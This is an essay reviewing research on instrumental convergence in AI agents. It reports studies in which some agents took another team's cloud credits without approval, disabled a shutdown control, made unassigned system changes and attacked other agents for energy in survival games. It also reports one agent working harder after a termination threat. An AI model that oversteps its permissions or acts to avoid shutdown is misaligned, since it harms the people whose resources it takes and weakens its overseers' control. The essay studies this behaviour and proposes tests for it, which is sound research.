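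Quantilization protects against rare, extreme plans but does little about common waste. If an agent reruns passing tests in half its ordinary runs, a quantilizer built on those runs could rerun them every time and stay within its limit on how much more likely any plan can become. Many harnesses already do something similar when they sample ten attempts and keep the best, which makes any plan at most ten times as likely as in a single attempt.

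### Resource-seeking in tests

Researchers have begun to look for the predicted behaviour in language models. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes it as six groups of tasks based on the classic list of convergent goals. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental behaviour. Because judges can disagree, the 2026 paper also measures how often two of them give the same label. Even an undisputed label shows only that a response fits a category, not that the model was pursuing resources as a means to something else.

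*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to testing why agents acquire resources. It gave ten models seven office and server tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. In others, the shortcut is to use someone else's priority account or disable a shutdown control.

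The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the experimenters blocked the official procedure, the figure rose to 37 of 210. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

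More direct evidence about instrumental reasons comes from comparing two versions of each task. The rules allowed the shortcut in both, but it helped with the task in only one. Agents used it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and 0.5% when it wasn't. Usefulness therefore mattered, as the thesis implies, and habit alone doesn't easily explain the gap. But using the shortcut wasn't disobedient in either version, because the rules allowed it.

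The behaviour was also limited. In the blocked version of the cloud task, GLM-5.1 first reduced the services safely, was still 500 credits short, and took only that amount from another team. It reported the transfer and said the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up with the Gemini models on three tasks, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the experimenters added an approved way for the agent to report that it was stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

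*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for more open-ended power-seeking. Seven models worked as system administrators on a Linux machine, completing a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. Corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resource acquisition was less common than unnecessary changes to the system's settings.

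Gemini's rate probably overstates its interest in power, because extra work can look like ambition. Gemini could see a list of upcoming tasks, treated the list as permission, and started tasks that nobody had assigned yet. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination.

Power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns (8.7%) as in those that took five or fewer (1.0%). Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a measure of difficulty, and the pattern remained when they compared attempts at the same task. But a longer run contains more actions that a judge could flag. If the long tasks averaged 18 turns and the short ones three, the difference per turn was much smaller, at about 0.5% versus 0.3%.

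Claude Opus 4.6 was the clearest case of an agent explaining its extra effort. Some agents received a warning that they would be terminated if fewer than 70% of their tests passed. At 69%, Opus went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and wrote that it was trying to get above 70%. This is instrumental reasoning, and it led to more work, but the warning gave Opus a direct reason to respond in roughly this way.

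### Survival games

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents that were running out of energy could attack each other to take more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. These figures correspond to five attacks and one attack, with only six trials per condition. Four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic never attacked in these trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked other agents in the study, so the behaviour isn't limited to GPT-4o. But it is hard to call the tendency convergent when several models lack it and a change of wording mostly removed it in GPT-4o.

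In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), thinking used energy. Five small models, with roughly four to nine billion parameters, ran for up to 30 simulated days. Each day they could answer exam questions to earn energy, give energy away, or do nothing. Every token they wrote used energy, and the prompt told them how much. An agent shut down when its energy reached zero. In the competitive version, each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy.

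In the main experiment, larger models paid more per token:

$$\text{cost} = 0.015 \times \text{tokens} \times \sqrt{\text{model size}}$$

In a second experiment, Hansen and colleagues removed the size factor, so every model paid the same low price. Dividing the energy each model used by its price per token shows how many tokens it wrote per day under the two prices:

| Model | Tokens per day at the low price | Main price relative to the low price | Tokens per day at the main price |
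|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3,660 | 2 times | 3,470 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 4,370 | 2 times | 4,230 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,730 | 2 times | 4,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,650 | 2.8 times | 7,780 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10,220 | 3 times | 10,020 |

The models wrote almost as much when each token used two or three times as much energy. At the low energy rate, every agent survived. At the main rate, Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, earned back only 38% of the energy it spent and shut down after about five days, and Qwen3-8B lasted 14 days on average. Five runs per setting may be too few to detect a modest cut in how much Qwen3.5-9B wrote, but to break even it would have had to write over 60% less without earning less.

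The agents wasted energy even though the prompt made energy the goal and wasting it fatal. An agent that valued energy as a means to its goal would have economised, or at least tried to. However, these models may not have been able to control the length of their own reasoning, and stronger models might do better.

The agents used spare energy in line with their instructions. In the competitive version, no agent gave any away. When the goal was to maximize the group's total energy, Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its turns on donations. Nearly all the agents' gifts went to the two largest models, and some donors shut down as a result. In a further version, agents could use a little energy to sabotage a job so that nobody earned from it. Only one model did this, four times in total.

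### Spending, saving and taking

In nearly all the escalation that researchers have measured in ordinary work, agents used an allowance that the harness or user had already provided. Moving another team's credits is different, because the agent gains resources it didn't have before. An agent that kept spending by another route after reaching its usage limit would also be different, but that case comes from one user's unconfirmed report.

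Subagents are harder to classify. Starting one gives the parent agent more tokens if the harness sets a separate limit for each subagent, but not if they all share one limit. No study has shown that parents start subagents to get more tokens.

Theorists also expected agents to build up resources for later use. A coding agent has little to build up, because its subagents and working history normally end with the run and unspent tokens are usually worth nothing to it afterwards. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a task in which an agent could hide notes for future sessions, but that task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. An agent may have had too little to gain, since each run was short and no later session came.

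Ordinary over-use looks least like the prediction in that it seems to involve little planning. An agent that gathers resources for a purpose must have some idea of how much it will need, and the agents in BAGEN usually guessed too low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated far more often when it was offered specialists for the same tasks, and GPT-5.5 used a calculator on sums it already got right without one. These look like habits triggered by a familiar cue. The unauthorised shortcuts look more deliberate. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could confirm 83 of them from the transcripts. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of these and had linked the shortcut to its task in 78.

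Telling agents the price cut their spending by more than half on short tool-use tasks but hardly changed it in *The Energy Society*. A strong response to price is consistent with the theory, since a rational resource-seeker buys less when the price goes up. Indifference to price counts against the theory, because it means the agent isn't weighing what it spends against what it gets.

There is a fair case that this behaviour is an early, mild form of the predicted tendency. Training that rewards success and ignores resource use should favour whatever makes success more likely, including more searches and more helpers. The agent doesn't have to plan this, just as plants evolved to grow towards light without planning to. On this view, agents waste steps because they have learned that acquiring resources is generally useful. As models improve, they should waste less but still tend to acquire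 resources. The office tasks support part of this view, since agents there took resources mainly when they were useful.

But a convergent tendency should appear in most capable agents, and this one doesn't. Some models delegate nearly every task and others hardly any, and many agents search too little or stop with work unfinished. Much of the extra resource use also doesn't make success more likely, since training could remove most of the tool calls in some models without making the answers worse. Inefficiency explains these facts more easily than an attempt to acquire resources does.

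The unauthorised transfers are the main exception, and they have little to do with uncertainty. GLM-5.1 had an exact figure for its credit shortfall, and it took the credits because the approved route was closed.

### How to tell the two apart

Varying whether extra resources are useful after the present task should show whether an agent gathers them for a reason or out of habit. Suppose the agent with the invoice bug has 100,000 tokens, the bug needs about 20,000, and a tool lets the agent claim another 100,000. In some runs, four harder bugs follow and the extra tokens carry over to them. In others, the extra tokens expire when the first bug is fixed. An agent that gathers resources for a reason would claim the extra tokens mainly when they carry over, while an agent that habitually uses every tool on its list would claim them about equally often in both cases.

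Experimenters could then remove the tool and leave a less obvious source of tokens, such as another team's unused allowance. An agent pursuing tokens would look for another way to get them, while one that had only a habit of using the tool would stop. The test would have to cover several unrelated goals, since a tendency that appears only in bug-fixing isn't convergent. It would also need a version whose prompt doesn't hint that having more tokens is good, because the agents in the survival games were following instructions when they collected energy.

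Experimenters should test Bostrom's argument from doubt separately, starting after the agent has finished the task. They could let the agent choose between a new check, which might reveal a mistake, and a rerun of one that had already passed, and vary the reward penalty for each check. An agent that reasoned like Bostrom's would ignore the reruns. It would keep running new checks if there was no penalty, but stop after a few if each one reduced its reward. An agent that checked out of habit would run about as many checks whatever the penalty, and would count the reruns as progress.
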